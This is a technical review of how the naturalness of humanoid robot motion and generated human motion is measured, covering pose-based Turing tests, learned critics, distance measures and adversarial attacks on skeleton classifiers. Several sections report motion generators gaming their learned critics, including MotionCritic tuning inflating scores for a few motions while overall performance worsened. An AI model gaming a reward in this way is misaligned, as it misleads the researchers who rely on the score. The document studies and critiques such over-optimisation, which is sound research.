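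In *Learning Robot Policies for Whole-Body Mobility Assistance via Dynamic Human Motion Generation*, Ban, Nagai, Erickson and colleagues (2026) train a simulated care recipient whom a robot helps to stand up or lifts and carries. Their discriminator learned from motion capture of six people, with twelve demonstrations per task. For standing up, a second person used two sticks in place of the robot's arms, and for lifting, the participants worked with the real robot. The discriminator receives only pairs of successive states of the person, so poor robot motion cannot directly lower the person's score.

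The simulated person in that study cooperates with the robot, and the researchers discard interactions that go wrong, so the simulation does not stress-test the robot. They also use the discriminator's score to measure realism when they compare versions of the simulated person. Only some of those versions were trained to improve such a score, so the comparison favours them whether or not people would find their motion more realistic.

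## Humanoid robots: telling robot from human by pose alone

RIGID's simulated people exist only in software, whereas humanoid robots can be filmed. Ordinary video is a poor test of how a robot moves, though, because a viewer who notices a metal shell already knows it's a robot. In *Towards Motion Turing Test*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by converting video of robots and people into the same plain body model. They propose that a robot passes the Motion Turing Test if people who see only these poses can't tell whether a robot or a person produced them.

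### A thousand clips on one body

The HHMotion dataset has 1,000 five-second clips of 15 kinds of action, such as standing, running and boxing. Half show people and half show humanoid robots of 11 models. Of the robot clips, 257 show real machines, mostly at robotics conferences and the 2025 World Humanoid Robot Games, and 243 show simulated ones. Ten volunteers appear in 365 of the human clips, and the other 135 come from YouTube. In some clips, the volunteers imitate robots.

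GVHMR, a program that estimates three-dimensional human poses from video, fitted a standard model of the human body called SMPL-X to every clip, so a robot appears on screen as a human-shaped figure with no texture. According to the supplementary material to *Towards Motion Turing Test*, the researchers began with over 21 hours of footage, cut 1,110 candidate clips from the 5 hours that were clear enough, and inspected the fitted poses frame by frame. They dropped clips with jitter, distorted bodies or impossible poses.

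Thirty university students and researchers, aged 20 to 30, each spent nearly 17 hours rating all 1,000 clips from 0 (completely robotic) to 5 (indistinguishable from human). Li and colleagues define a slightly different test, in which people guess whether a clip came from a robot. The ratings measure human-likeness, so they don't show how often people would guess correctly.

The researchers then excluded five raters who were in the worst quarter both for distance from the average rating and for agreement with its ranking of the clips. This rule can exclude raters even when the whole group agrees well, and removing dissenters tends to raise agreement whether or not they were wrong. The remaining 25 still typically differed from the average by about one point, and their rankings correlated with it at 0.55. Individual ratings are therefore noisy, but averaging 25 of them should reduce the random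 error for one clip to roughly 0.2 points.

### How people and robots scored

The table gives the average rating for some of the actions. A dash means Li and colleagues did not publish an average for that kind of robot.

| Action | People | Real robots | Simulated robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | 3.92 | 2.61 | – |
| Sitting | 4.18 | 2.63 | – |
| Standing | 3.80 | 1.97 | – |
| Dancing | 3.47 | 2.26 | 2.50 |
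| Kicking a ball | 3.93 | 1.79 | 2.70 |
| Running | 3.73 | 1.47 | 2.45 |
| Boxing | 3.76 | 1.23 | 2.41 |
| Jumping | 4.43 | 1.20 | 1.97 |
| Waving | 3.70 | – | 3.35 |

Robots scored below people in all of these actions, and real robots were furthest behind in jumping, boxing and running. But people also scored well below 5. Their lowest published average was 3.13, for skiing, which is lower than simulated robots scored for waving. A rating is therefore little help in telling whether a clip shows a robot or a person unless it is compared with ratings of people doing the same action.

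Li and colleagues do not explain why real people scored so low. Raters may avoid the ends of a scale, or may have become suspicious because half the clips showed robots. Errors in the fitted poses could also make people look odd. The volunteers who imitated robots would lower the human average if it includes them. Whatever the cause, a robot whose walking averaged 3.92 would already match people, so training it to score 5 would mean making it look more human to these raters than people do.

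Li and colleagues conclude from the simulated robots' higher scores that simulation allows more precise or idealised movement. Another explanation is that the simulated movement began as human movement. It comes from motion-capture recordings that other researchers had retargeted, meaning they converted a person's joint movements into ones a robot's body can make. Li and colleagues appear to have just replayed the retargeted movements in a simulator and recorded the result.

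If so, the simulated clips are a useful control, because no robot had to keep its balance or move with real motors. Yet in all five actions with figures for both kinds of robot, the gap between simulated robots and people was more than half the gap between real robots and people. For jumping, the gap was 2.46 points in simulation and 3.23 on real machines. Much of why robots seem unnatural may therefore be due to retargeting, their body shape or the pose estimator, rather than how well they control their movements. The comparison is rough, since the clips show different robots and different jumps. Running the original human recordings through the same procedure would give a much clearer answer.

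The ratings for standing support the same conclusion. Real robots averaged only 1.97, lower than for walking or dancing, although a standing robot has hardly any movement to get wrong. The raters must have reacted to its posture, to small tremors, or to errors in the fitted body.

### A critic trained on the ratings

Li and colleagues also trained a critic, PTR-Net, to predict the average rating of a clip. It works in three stages:

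1. A recurrent network processes the sequence of poses both forwards and backwards in time.
2. A graph network, in which each node is a joint, combines information across joints and neighbouring frames.
3. An attention layer gives more weight to the most informative moments, and a small final network outputs the rating.

The training loss is the squared difference between the predicted and actual rating, plus a term that penalizes predictions that fluctuate over time. The researchers trained on 80% of the clips and tested on the rest. They compared PTR-Net with other networks trained on poses and with two vision-language models, which take video and written instructions and output text. They prompted the vision-language models in several ways, including with six example clips and their ratings.

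| Model | Mean absolute error | Rank correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| PTR-Net | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| MotionBERT, fine-tuned | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Small Transformer | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, best correlation | 1.27 | 0.23 |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 1.77 | undefined |

Qwen3-VL-Plus gave every clip the same rating, so its rank correlation can't be computed. The comparison was uneven, since PTR-Net had about 800 rated clips to learn from and the vision-language models had at most six. Both vision-language models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better. PTR-Net matched the average rating more closely than a typical individual rater did, both in the size of its errors and in how it ranked the clips.

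A correlation of 0.68 across people and robots together could come mostly from telling the two groups apart. Suppose the ratings of people and robots average 1.5 points apart, with a standard deviation of 0.7 within each group. These figures are invented but plausible given the averages above. A model that identified the source perfectly, and gave every human clip one rating and every robot clip another, would have a mean absolute error of 0.56 and a rank correlation of about 0.75. It would slightly outperform PTR-Net on both measures, yet it could not rank one robot's movement above another's. The classifiers in the Navigation Turing Test had this weakness. A correlation calculated on robot clips alone, preferably within one action, would show whether PTR-Net has it too.

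Li and colleagues give the proportions of training and test clips, but not how they divided them. If they did so at random, the same 11 robots and ten volunteers appear in both sets, and PTR-Net could do well by recognising a particular robot and predicting the rating people usually gave it.

Li and colleagues tested one robot from outside the dataset, XPeng's IRON. People rated it 4.36 on average, and PTR-Net predicted 4.25. They take the close match as evidence that the model can handle unfamiliar robots, but one robot can't establish that, especially one rated so close to the human end of the scale. A model that gave high ratings to any smooth motion would also have done well on this test. IRON's 4.36 is higher than the average human rating for every action in the table except jumping. By this measure, at least one robot already looks as human as people do, though how it would score in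 boxing or jumping is unknown.

PTR-Net's inputs also leave out some of what people object to. Preprocessing removes the body's overall position and rotation from each clip, so a figure whose feet slide across the floor can produce the same input as one that walks properly. During training, the researchers added random noise to the joints while keeping the ratings unchanged. This should make the model less sensitive to errors in the fitted poses, but it may also make it less sensitive to a robot's real tremor.

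### People imitating robots

Human motion usually looks human, but the clips of volunteers imitating robots look robotic. A perfect source classifier should label these clips human, while a perfect critic of naturalness should give them low ratings, so a model can't satisfy both standards on the same clip.

Li and colleagues found that ratings of the imitators partly overlapped with those of the robots. In some pairs of dance clips, the person and the robot received nearly identical scores. PTR-Net's predictions were distributed much like the raters' scores, as a critic's should be.

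The researchers infer that poses alone are not enough to tell such people from robots reliably, and that true human-likeness also involves intention and adaptability. Neither conclusion follows from the ratings. Someone can give a clip 2 out of 5 and still be confident that it shows a person acting silly. Two clips can also be equally robotic in different ways, and a source classifier might detect the difference even if raters give them the same score. Testing the claim about poses would require people and a classifier to guess the source of these clips.

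Including imitators in the reference data also changes what a discriminator learns. Suppose half of all robot clips contain a certain stiff turn of the torso that people never make. An ideal discriminator gives the turn a score of 0. If the researchers then add imitators until 10% of the human clips contain the turn, its score rises to 0.1/0.6, or about 0.17. The discriminator is still correct about origin, since people did make those movements, but it is a worse measure of naturalness because a machine-like movement now scores above 0.

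### Detecting robots mistaken for people

*I-Robot*, by Kim and colleagues, deals only with whether a motion comes from a human or a robot. The researchers worry that a humanoid in ordinary clothes could pass for a person in surveillance footage, for example to give someone a false alibi. They built the HvH (HumanVsHumanoid) dataset, with 38 humanoid platforms and 11 actions that both people and robots perform, and trained a classifier to identify the source from a sequence of poses.

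The classifier has two branches, one for the poses themselves and one for the changes from each pose to the next. It then combines the two using a learned weighting for each feature channel. The first branch can detect an unusual posture or proportion even in a motionless figure, while the second can detect abrupt starts or unnaturally even speeds. Kim and colleagues report that the model consistently outperformed standard sequence and skeleton classifiers on HvH.

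A classifier needs to do more than outperform others on one dataset before it can be used as evidence. A forger can use a robot that went on sale after the classifier was trained, so the classifier should be tested on robot models that are absent from its training data. The robots in the test should also wear clothes, because a pose estimator may make characteristic mistakes on bare metal joints, and a coat could remove those mistakes by hiding the joints.

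Even an accurate detector would work poorly for routine surveillance when robots are rare. If one figure in 10,000 is a robot and the detector wrongly flags 1% of people, it raises about 100 false alarms for every robot present.

A classifier that accurately tells robots from humans is not necessarily a good measure of naturalness. If robots reliably hold their wrists at a slightly odd angle, that angle is excellent evidence that a pose came from a robot, even if viewers would care little about it.

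### Errors from the pose estimator and the camera

The classifiers and raters in these studies were given only a pose estimator's reconstruction of the robot's movement. Gan, Li and colleagues (2026), several of whom also worked on the Motion Turing Test, note in *HumanoidPose* that both the test and *I-Robot* represent robots with models of the human body. They argue that the joints, body shapes and assumptions about movement in such models do not correspond directly to those of a robot, and instead trained separate estimators for different humanoids.

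Li and colleagues checked this risk by labelling 14 joints by hand in 50 robot videos and comparing four human pose estimators. GVHMR had the lowest average error, at 28 pixels, compared with 58 to 66 for the others. But when the evaluation program aligned each estimated figure as closely as possible with the labels, GVHMR and its nearest rival, PromptHMR, were practically equal, at 25.3 and 25.4 pixels. GVHMR's advantage therefore came mostly from placing the whole figure more accurately in the picture, not from estimating the pose better.

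The check also used flat images, so an arm wrongly estimated as pointing toward the camera could still match the labels. A discriminator could use the estimator's errors as a shortcut if they differ between robots and people, but the check can't measure that difference because it included no videos of people.

*Vision as Proprioception* (Jiang, Heyrman and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of how much room for improvement there is. They trained a network to estimate robots' joint angles directly and compared its estimates for three real humanoids with recordings from the robots' own sensors. On each robot, its error was 18% to 32% lower than the best alternative's. The alternatives included PromptHMR followed by retargeting to the robot. These percentages do not transfer directly to HHMotion, because retargeting can add errors and Li and colleagues never convert their figures back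 into robot poses.

The errors could bias the ratings in either direction. An estimator built for human movement may make a robot look more human by smoothing out its tremor or bending its limbs into more familiar positions. It may also lose track of an unfamiliar joint and produce a twitch that the robot never made. The frame-by-frame inspection would have removed the worst twitches, but it may also have removed some robots that really did twitch.

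Differences in filming also make shortcuts possible. The real robot clips come mostly from event footage and broadcasts, where the camera may move and the robot may be far away, while most of the human clips come from volunteers the researchers recruited. The body model removes the background, but a moving camera, a distant figure or a low frame rate can still affect the estimated poses. Comparing the real robots with only the 135 human clips from YouTube would reduce this difference, and filming people and robots with the same camera in the same place would nearly eliminate it.

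Shuffling the frames is an easier check. *Probing Identity-Specific Motion Signatures* (2026) used it on networks that identify people from video of their basketball free throws. Networks that could see faces and jerseys lost a moderate amount of accuracy, while those given only silhouettes lost much more. If a robot classifier stayed accurate on shuffled frames, it would have to be using posture or body proportions, not movement. If its accuracy fell, it might have been relying on human rhythm or on jitter from the pose estimator, since shuffling destroys both.

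PTR-Net depends heavily on its temporal stage. Without it, the correlation with human ratings fell from 0.68 to 0.36. This suggests that the prediction depends on movement as well as static posture, but that movement could come from the robot or from the pose estimator. The raters watched the same reconstructions that PTR-Net received, so even a critic that predicted their ratings perfectly would reproduce any influence the estimator had on them. Gan and colleagues recorded a physical robot's joint positions alongside ordinary video. Showing raters the same movement on the same body, once from the recorded positions and once from the poses estimated from video, would measure the estimator's influence directly.

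### Tracking error and perceived quality

Robot engineers often avoid these difficulties by giving a robot a reference motion to copy and measuring how far its joints deviate from that motion. *HumanTracker* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested how well these errors agree with human judgments. Six doctoral researchers in humanoid robotics compared 6,000 pairs of clips, each pair showing a simulated humanoid attempting the same motion under two of four tracking policies.

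Liu and colleagues then trained a critic, HumanScore, on these preferences. Its input for each frame is 539 numbers, including the reference pose, the robot's joints and the forces on the robot's feet. The following table shows how often each measure ranked two clips in the same order as the human judge, on motions held out from training. Random rankings would match half the time.

| Measure | Agreement with judges | 95% interval |
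|---|---|---|
| HumanScore | 90.8% | 87.4–93.8% |
| Position of body parts | 84.1% | 79.7–88.0% |
| Joint velocity error | 84.0% | 79.8–87.9% |
| Joint angle error | 80.5% | 76.0–84.8% |
| Foot contact accuracy | 78.8% | 73.7–83.6% |
| Average jerk | 72.3% | 67.5–76.9% |

Tracking error usually predicts which clip people prefer, but it picks the wrong one about one time in five. On motions that involve handling objects, for example, the TWIST2 policy had a smaller joint angle error than SONIC (0.111 radians against 0.128), but its HumanScore was only about half as high (28.3 against 54.6). Tracking error is averaged over joints and frames, so it gives little weight to a foot that slides or lands at the wrong moment, which viewers notice at once. HumanScore's agreement with the judges improved steadily as its window grew from one second to five, so discriminators that receive only two successive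 poses may measure naturalness poorly.

HumanScore's lead over the simple measures may come partly from recognising which policy produced each motion. Every pair compares two of the same four policies, some much better than others, and the inputs include each policy's motor commands, which could make the policies easy to recognise. A critic that recognised them and always preferred the generally better one would get many pairs right. Liu and colleagues kept training and test motions separate and used every pairing of policies equally often, but neither precaution prevents this. They acknowledge that their test covers new motions but not new policies.

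The judges were also instructed to consider first whether either robot had fallen or failed, then jitter, foot sliding and the consistency of its walking, and last whether the whole body moved naturally. HumanScore therefore measures how well a robot copies a motion, with naturalness as one part of that.

### From rating to reward

Li and colleagues suggest that PTR-Net could serve as a reward in reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues decline to use HumanScore that way for now, warning that a policy could exploit the critic's imperfections. They say doing so would require explicit regularisation and an independent evaluation by people. Their caution applies at least as strongly to PTR-Net, which was trained on far fewer clips.

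Before using PTR-Net as a reward, researchers would need to know that it can rank two versions of the same action by the same robot. They would also need to test it on poses straight from a simulator. PTR-Net was trained on poses that GVHMR reconstructed from video, so it might rate exact simulated poses, fitted to a human body by another method, higher or lower for reasons unrelated to how the robot moves.

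The clearest test of whether a policy would exploit PTR-Net would be to train one against a frozen copy and save versions along the way. New raters would then score clips of these versions, mixed with clips of people performing the same actions. If PTR-Net's predictions kept rising after the raters' scores levelled off or fell, the policy would be exploiting PTR-Net. Researchers could also stop training once the robot's ratings matched those of people, instead of pushing it toward a 5, which people rarely get.

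## Text-to-motion generators scored by distance measures and critics

A text-to-motion generator turns a written description, such as "a person is doing a dance", into a few seconds of skeletal animation. These generators usually don't use a physics engine, so the figure can float or slide its feet along the floor. Researchers in this field have trained a critic on thousands of human choices, tuned a generator to score well with it, and asked new people to judge the results. PTR-Net has not yet been tested this way.

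### The Fréchet distance

The field's standard measure of quality is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which comes from image generation. A pre-trained network, called the encoder, turns each motion into a list of features. A program then computes the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ of those features, once for recordings and once for generated motions, and compares them:

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½).

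Here tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The distance is zero when both the means and the covariances match, and lower is better.

With a single feature, the formula reduces to (μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)², where μ is the mean and σ is the standard deviation. Suppose the feature is walking speed, and people average 1.3 metres per second with a standard deviation of 0.2. A generator that produces exactly 1.1 in half its clips and exactly 1.5 in the other half has the same mean and standard deviation, so its distance is 0. A discriminator given the same speeds could tell the generated clips from the recorded ones almost perfectly, because hardly any recorded walk has a speed of exactly 1.1 or 1.5.

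The Fréchet distance also depends on the encoder. The usual text-to-motion encoder was trained to match motions with their captions. Captions rarely mention whether the feet slide, so matching them rarely requires that information, and the distance may miss foot skating. Adding foot skating to recorded motion and recomputing the distance would test this directly.

### Adversaries and preference critics

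Critic accuracy, despite its name, is a discriminator's accuracy on held-out motions, and so gives a lower bound on the total variation distance.

A critic trained on preferences scores one clip at a time, so it can identify a bad clip but cannot detect a lack of variety across clips. The table shows how the three measures should respond to three faults.

| Fault | Fréchet distance | Critic accuracy | Preference critic |
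|---|---|---|---|
| Feet slide in some clips | Worsens if the features record it | Rises if the inputs show it | Lowers those clips' scores if raters minded |
| Every clip is the same good walk | Worsens | Rises | No effect |
| A faint artefact that nobody notices | Worsens if the features record it | Rises if the inputs show it | Little effect |

### Automated measures against human ratings

Voas, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *What is the Best Automated Metric for Text to Motion Generation?*, compared automated measures with human ratings of 1,400 motions. The motions came in equal numbers from four generators and from the recordings in HumanML3D, a captioned dataset. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk watched a textured figure perform each motion in a lit room. They rated the motion's naturalness from 0 to 4, with three ratings per motion, and separately rated how well it fitted its text.

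The table gives correlations with naturalness. For errors and distances, a useful measure should have a negative correlation.

| Measure | Across the five sources | Across single motions |
|---|---|---|
| Fréchet distance | −0.27 | – |
| R-precision | 0.76 | 0.04 |
| Variance error of the root joint | −0.91 | 0.01 |
| Position error of the other joints | −0.23 | −0.25 |
| MoBERT, fitted to ratings | 0.99 | 0.53 |

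R-precision is the share of motions whose own caption is among the closest matches in a batch of 32. The two error measures compare a generated motion with the recording for the same caption. MoBERT is the researchers' own critic, a network trained first to judge whether captions and motions belong together and then to predict ratings.

The Fréchet distance did poorly, with a correlation of −0.27, but a correlation across five sources is very uncertain. The usual approximation gives a 95% confidence interval from about −0.93 to 0.80. The study therefore does not establish whether the measure tracks naturalness. Voas and colleagues acknowledge that it might do better with larger samples.

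The variance error of the root joint ranked the sources well but was useless for judging single motions. A measure can therefore be good enough for choosing between generators even if it cannot identify the better of two clips.

### Generated motion rated above recordings

The GENEA challenge compares systems that generate gestures to accompany speech. Raters judge how human-like the gestures are separately from how well they suit the speech. According to Voas and colleagues, raters in 2022 found gestures from current methods at least as natural as motion capture, but less well suited to the speech.

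*Aligning Human Motion Generation with Human Perceptions* (2024) reports a similar reversal for everyday actions. Volunteers compared 120 recordings from HumanAct12, a dataset of 12 kinds of action, with motions from MDM, a diffusion model trained on that dataset. They preferred the generated motion in 62.5% of pairs and the recording in 15.8%, and found the rest similar. The researchers attribute this preference to faults in the recordings.

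Neither the Fréchet distance nor a discriminator can register such an improvement, because both treat the reference data as perfect.

### How human choices trained MotionCritic

The same study trained a critic, MotionCritic, on human choices. Its dataset, MotionPercept, consists of groups of four 60-frame motions generated from the same prompt, mostly by MDM. Ten annotators, who did not see the prompts, picked the most natural motion in each group or answered "all good" or "all bad". For smaller sets of motions from another generator, FLAME, they picked the worst of the four.

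The annotators' instructions told them to reject jitter, sliding feet, distorted limbs and bodies that pass through themselves. An expert checked 10% of each batch, and the annotators redid any batch in which fewer than 90% of the checked answers matched the expert's. When all ten annotators answered the same 312 questions, they were unanimous on 82%. The shared instructions and the checking must have contributed to this high agreement, so untrained viewers might agree less.

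Each best-of-four choice gives three pairs, in which the chosen motion beats each of the others. MotionCritic, C, assigns every motion a number, and the loss for a pair is

−log σ(C(better) − C(worse)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z).

If the better motion scores 2 points higher, the model predicts that people will choose it 88% of the time, and the loss is 0.13. The loss is 0.69 if the scores are equal and 2.13 if the better motion scores 2 points lower. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, and both motions in a pair come from the same prompt, so adding 5 points to every boxing motion would leave it unchanged. A boxing clip that scores higher than a walking clip is therefore not necessarily more natural.

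The researchers trained on 46,740 pairs and tested on 5,823. The table shows how often each measure ranked a held-out pair in the same order as the annotators.

| Measure | MDM | FLAME |
|---|---|---|
| MotionCritic | 85.1% | 81.4% |
| Contact between person and ground | 71.8% | 69.8% |
| Jerk | 65.5% | 65.8% |
| Physical foot contact | 64.8% | 66.0% |
| Joint position error | 62.7% | 58.4% |
| MoBERT | 49.4% | 52.4% |

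MoBERT had by far the best results for single motions in the 2023 study, but here it was close to chance. Comparing motions from one prompt is a harder test, because it doesn't help a critic to have learned which kinds of action are usually generated well. The motions also came from different generators. A critic's agreement with people on its own dataset is therefore a poor predictor of its agreement on other datasets.

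MotionCritic's accuracy on the MDM pairs fell from 85.1% to 80.1% when the researchers split the data so that no annotator's choices appeared in both the training and test sets. Some of the original accuracy probably came from learning individual annotators' tastes. The critic's errors were also concentrated in pairs with similar scores, so it is least reliable for small differences.

*MotionRFT* (2026), which trains its own preference reward on MotionPercept, points out that the test set always lists the preferred motion first. A model that received both motions together could get every pair right by always choosing the first. MotionCritic scores each motion separately, so it cannot exploit the order, but future tests should shuffle the pairs.

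In another test, the researchers sorted 1,190 HumanAct12 recordings into five groups by critic score, and five new volunteers compared motions from different groups. The volunteers' preferences followed the critic's order, but the Fréchet distance did not. That comparison is probably unfair to the Fréchet distance. If it was computed between each group and the whole dataset, the most typical group would score best, even if another group's motions looked better.

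### Tuning a generator on MotionCritic

The researchers then tuned MDM to raise its critic score. Each round of tuning had four steps:

1. MDM takes an ordinary training step on recordings.
2. It starts from random noise and removes part of it, stopping at a randomly chosen point.
3. From there it predicts the finished motion in one jump, and MotionCritic scores the prediction.
4. MDM's weights change to raise the score, with a penalty for departing from the previous round's output.

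MDM had already trained for 350,000 rounds, and the tuning lasted only 800. Five new volunteers compared motions from different stages, and their ratings of quality kept rising through round 800. So people did check the gains, and by their judgement quality did not fall within the period tested. Other measures got worse:

| Tuning rounds | Average critic score | Fréchet distance | Action recognised | Foot-contact error (×1,000) |
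|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.64 | 0.13 | 98% | 0.95 |
| 400 | 2.54 | 0.11 | 98% | 1.2 |
| 600 | 2.78 | 0.18 | 98% | 1.3 |
| 700 | 3.45 | 0.54 | 92% | 1.7 |
| 800 | 2.73 | 0.50 | 88% | 1.2 |

The fourth column shows how often an automatic classifier recognised the action that MDM was supposed to produce. After 600 rounds, the classifier's error rate had risen from 2% to 12%. The volunteers never saw the prompts, so their ratings do not rule out that the motions matched the prompts less well. The errors may also come from the classifier itself, since better-looking motion could differ from the flawed recordings. Asking volunteers to name each action would help settle the question.

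The last column measures how inconsistent the body's acceleration is with its foot contacts. By round 700, this error was almost 80% higher than at the start, although the critic score, which is a learned reward, had risen by about 5 points. The researchers conclude that the physical measure reflects human preference poorly. That may be true, but the result could also mean that people and the critic overlook some physical faults.

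They also report that the tuned generators exploited the critic when the reward had no limit. A few particular motions received inflated scores, which raised the average critic score while overall performance got worse. The researchers give no figures for this. To prevent this, they stopped rewarding increases above a score of 12, roughly the highest score that real recordings received.

The penalty in step 4 compares the generator's output with that of the previous round, not the original model's, so it slows each change but allows many small changes to add up. The ordinary training step does more to keep the generator's output close to the recordings. The printed loss for the critic score, −σ(12 − s), has the wrong sign, since minimising it would lower the score s. This is presumably a misprint, because scores rose in the experiment.

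MotionCritic's scores also change steeply when a little noise is added to natural motion. This may help it detect subtle faults, but a generator might also raise its score through tiny changes that nobody would see as an improvement. *Aligning Human Motion Generation with Human Perceptions* advises using the critic as either a measure or a training loss, but not both at once, so the claim of improvement rests on the volunteers' ratings.

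### Physical plausibility

Zhao, Jia and colleagues (2025) argue in *PP-Motion* that people's judgement is an incomplete standard because a motion can look realistic and still be physically impossible. In one MotionPercept pair, annotators chose a motion that floats and skates over a more physically plausible one.

PP-Motion is a critic trained on both physical errors and the annotators' choices. To measure the physical errors, the researchers trained a policy in a physics simulator to copy each MotionPercept motion as closely as possible. The error is the distance between the original motion and the simulated copy. For the physical part of the training, the loss is lower when the critic's scores correlate more strongly with the simulator's results.

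| | MotionCritic | PP-Motion |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with physical labels, MDM | 0.33 | 0.73 |
| Correlation with physical labels, FLAME | 0.15 | 0.66 |
| Agreement with annotators, MDM | 85.07% | 85.18% |
| Agreement with annotators, FLAME | 67.66% | 68.82% |

MotionCritic's scores correlated only weakly with the physical labels, and the correlation was negative for two of HumanAct12's 12 actions. A simple measure of floating correlated more strongly on both sets, at 0.38 and 0.48. PP-Motion's much higher correlations are less surprising, since it trained on labels of this kind.

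Zhao and colleagues also say that physical labels improve agreement with people, but the evidence is very thin. The gain is 0.11 percentage points on the MDM pairs, or about six pairs out of 5,823, and about seven pairs out of roughly 600 on FLAME.

The FLAME results are a more serious problem for MotionCritic. Its developers reported 81.4% agreement, but Zhao and colleagues got 67.7%. The two groups' results for several simpler measures match, so they probably used the same test pairs but ran the critic differently. If the lower figure is right, MotionCritic does slightly worse on an unfamiliar generator than the simple measure of ground contact (69.8%).

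The physical labels also have faults. They depend on the policy's skill, so an athletic motion that a person can perform receives a large error if the policy cannot copy it. A slow or nearly motionless clip is easy to copy, so it receives a small error, a weakness that *Skeleton2Stage* had to correct when scoring dances. HumanAct12 also includes sitting, which the simulated body cannot copy because the simulation has no chair.

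Zhao and colleagues tuned MDM on PP-Motion for 100 steps. The critic's average score rose from −0.09 to 0.61, and the error between the simulated copies and the generated motions fell by 17%, from 76 to 63 millimetres. The drop in error is more informative than the critic score, but it comes from the same copying procedure that produced the training labels. The error could also have fallen merely because the motion became slower. Human ratings, along with the speed and range of the motion before and after tuning, would help rule that out.

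### Rewards for matching the text

Some generators are tuned with a reward that measures how well their motion fits the text, not how natural it is. *EasyTune* (Tan, Weng and colleagues, 2026) used a reward model that compares motions with captions, trained on captioned recordings and its own retrieval mistakes without human preferences.

Tuning one generator, MLD, raised its R-precision from 0.481 to 0.581 when only the closest caption counted. Real recordings scored 0.511. The tuned motions therefore appeared to match their captions better than the recordings did, which suggests that the generator had learned to produce features that such encoders respond to. This does not necessarily make the motion worse, and the Fréchet distance also improved, from 0.473 to 0.132.

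Tan and colleagues looked for over-optimisation, which they call reward hacking, by asking people to compare motions from before and after tuning. They used 100 prompts, with five participants judging each motion. The tuned generators did better, and the researchers conclude there was no sign of reward hacking. But comparing only the start and end of tuning cannot show whether quality peaked partway through and then declined. Ratings at several stages, like those in the MotionCritic study, would be a better test.

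They nevertheless list reward hacking as a failure case in their supplement, warning that over-fitting to the reward may produce motion that fits the text but is physically unrealistic. They support stopping early based on validation results and limiting how many of the generator's weights can change. They also tried a penalty for departing from the original model. It brought diversity slightly closer to that of recordings (from 9.465 to 9.482, compared with 9.503 for recordings) but worsened the Fréchet distance from 0.132 to 0.172.

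### Biomechanical rules for generated video

*HumanScore* (2026) scores people in AI-generated videos without training a discriminator or a critic on them. It reconstructs a three-dimensional body from each video and checks for six kinds of fault, such as extra limbs, bones that change length and joints that bend too far. For five of the six, the score is

100 × (1 − 0.5 × frequency − 0.3 × severity − 0.2 × persistence),

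where frequency is the share of frames with a violation, severity is how bad the violations are, and persistence is the longest unbroken run of them as a share of the video. For bone length, the score depends on how far each bone departs from its typical length in the video.

The researchers set the thresholds using 100 laboratory motion-capture trials, which then scored 99.77 on average. They gave 13 video generators the same 102 prompts and compared the results with real internet videos. The table includes the generators with the highest and lowest overall scores.

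| | Real videos | Seedance 1.0 Pro fast | Sora-2 | CogVideoX-5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra limbs | 100 | 94.2 | 91.9 | 88.5 |
| Bone length | 92.0 | 93.6 | 89.7 | 59.1 |
| Joint range | 99.9 | 86.8 | 77.8 | 58.9 |
| Self-collision | 89.1 | 85.8 | 83.8 | 69.7 |
| Extreme speeds | 97.7 | 97.1 | 73.9 | 80.1 |
| Smoothness | 98.6 | 98.1 | 73.1 | 92.5 |
| Overall | 96.2 | 92.6 | 81.7 | 74.8 |

A generator's particular fault is visible in the separate rows but not in an overall score. Joint range distinguishes the sources best, since no generator scored above 86.8. Bone length is less trustworthy because six of the 13 generators scored higher than the real videos. Real people's bones don't change length, so reconstruction errors must account for much of the real videos' shortfall. The real videos matched the generated ones in type of action but not in intensity, which could affect the comparison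 of speeds.

HumanScore ranked the generators in nearly the same order as about 1,200 comparisons by researchers in AI and biomechanics. This supports using it to rank generators, but does not show that it can identify the better of two similar clips.

Explicit rules are less open to shortcuts than discriminators, but they cover only the faults that someone thought to include and could measure. The researchers tried to assess ground contact and balance, then left both out because estimates from a single camera were unreliable. A figure whose feet slide across the floor can therefore score well. A figure that hardly moves can also score well, so a generator tuned to raise this score could do so by making people stand still. The researchers note that cautious generators tend to produce smoother motion with too little action.

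## Deliberate attacks on classifiers of movement

Some researchers deliberately attack classifiers of movement, and people who run automated web traffic have a practical reason to do the same. A policy or generator can also exploit a discriminator, but as a by-product of being optimized for a high score. RIGID's simulated people were designed as adversaries of the robot, not of a classifier.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a neural network misclassifies it, although people notice little or no difference. Small changes can have a large effect because a classifier adds up many inputs. A two-second clip of 23 joints at 30 frames per second contains 4,140 coordinates. If moving any one of them by a millimetre shifts the log-odds of "human" by only 0.001, then moving them all by a millimetre, each in the direction that raises the score, shifts the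 log-odds by 4.14. That is enough to raise the classifier's output from 0.12 to about 0.90. Random errors of the same size mostly cancel and would typically shift the log-odds by about 0.06. A classifier can therefore handle noisy recordings well and still be fooled by deliberately chosen changes.

### Altered skeletons in action recognition

A skeleton-based action recogniser labels the action, such as walking or kicking, in a sequence of joint positions. *Towards Understanding the Adversarial Vulnerability of Skeleton-based Action Recognition* (2020) sets two conditions for a serious attack on one. People should find it hard to tell the altered sequence from the original, so that a supervisor checking a surveillance system would blame the system for the mistake and not suspect the person on camera. Someone should also be able to perform the altered action in front of a real system.

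Later studies confirmed that slight changes to joint positions can change the predicted action, and asked people to judge the results. *Understanding the Robustness of Skeleton-based Action Recognition under Adversarial Attack* (2021) introduced an attack called SMART. It points out that an attack can always reach a high success rate if nobody minds how the motion looks. *BASAR* (2021) recruited 50 people aged 20 to 54 for three tests:

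- Deceitfulness, in which each trial used an attacked motion with its true label and the classifier's new one.
- Naturalness, which compared attacks that stay close to plausible human motion with attacks that do not.
- Indistinguishability, in which the attacked motion had to survive side-by-side scrutiny.

*Understanding the Vulnerability of Skeleton-based Human Activity Recognition via Black-box Attack* (2022) used the same three tests. About a quarter of its raters had done research on action recognition or adversarial attacks, so they were probably harder to fool than the general public.

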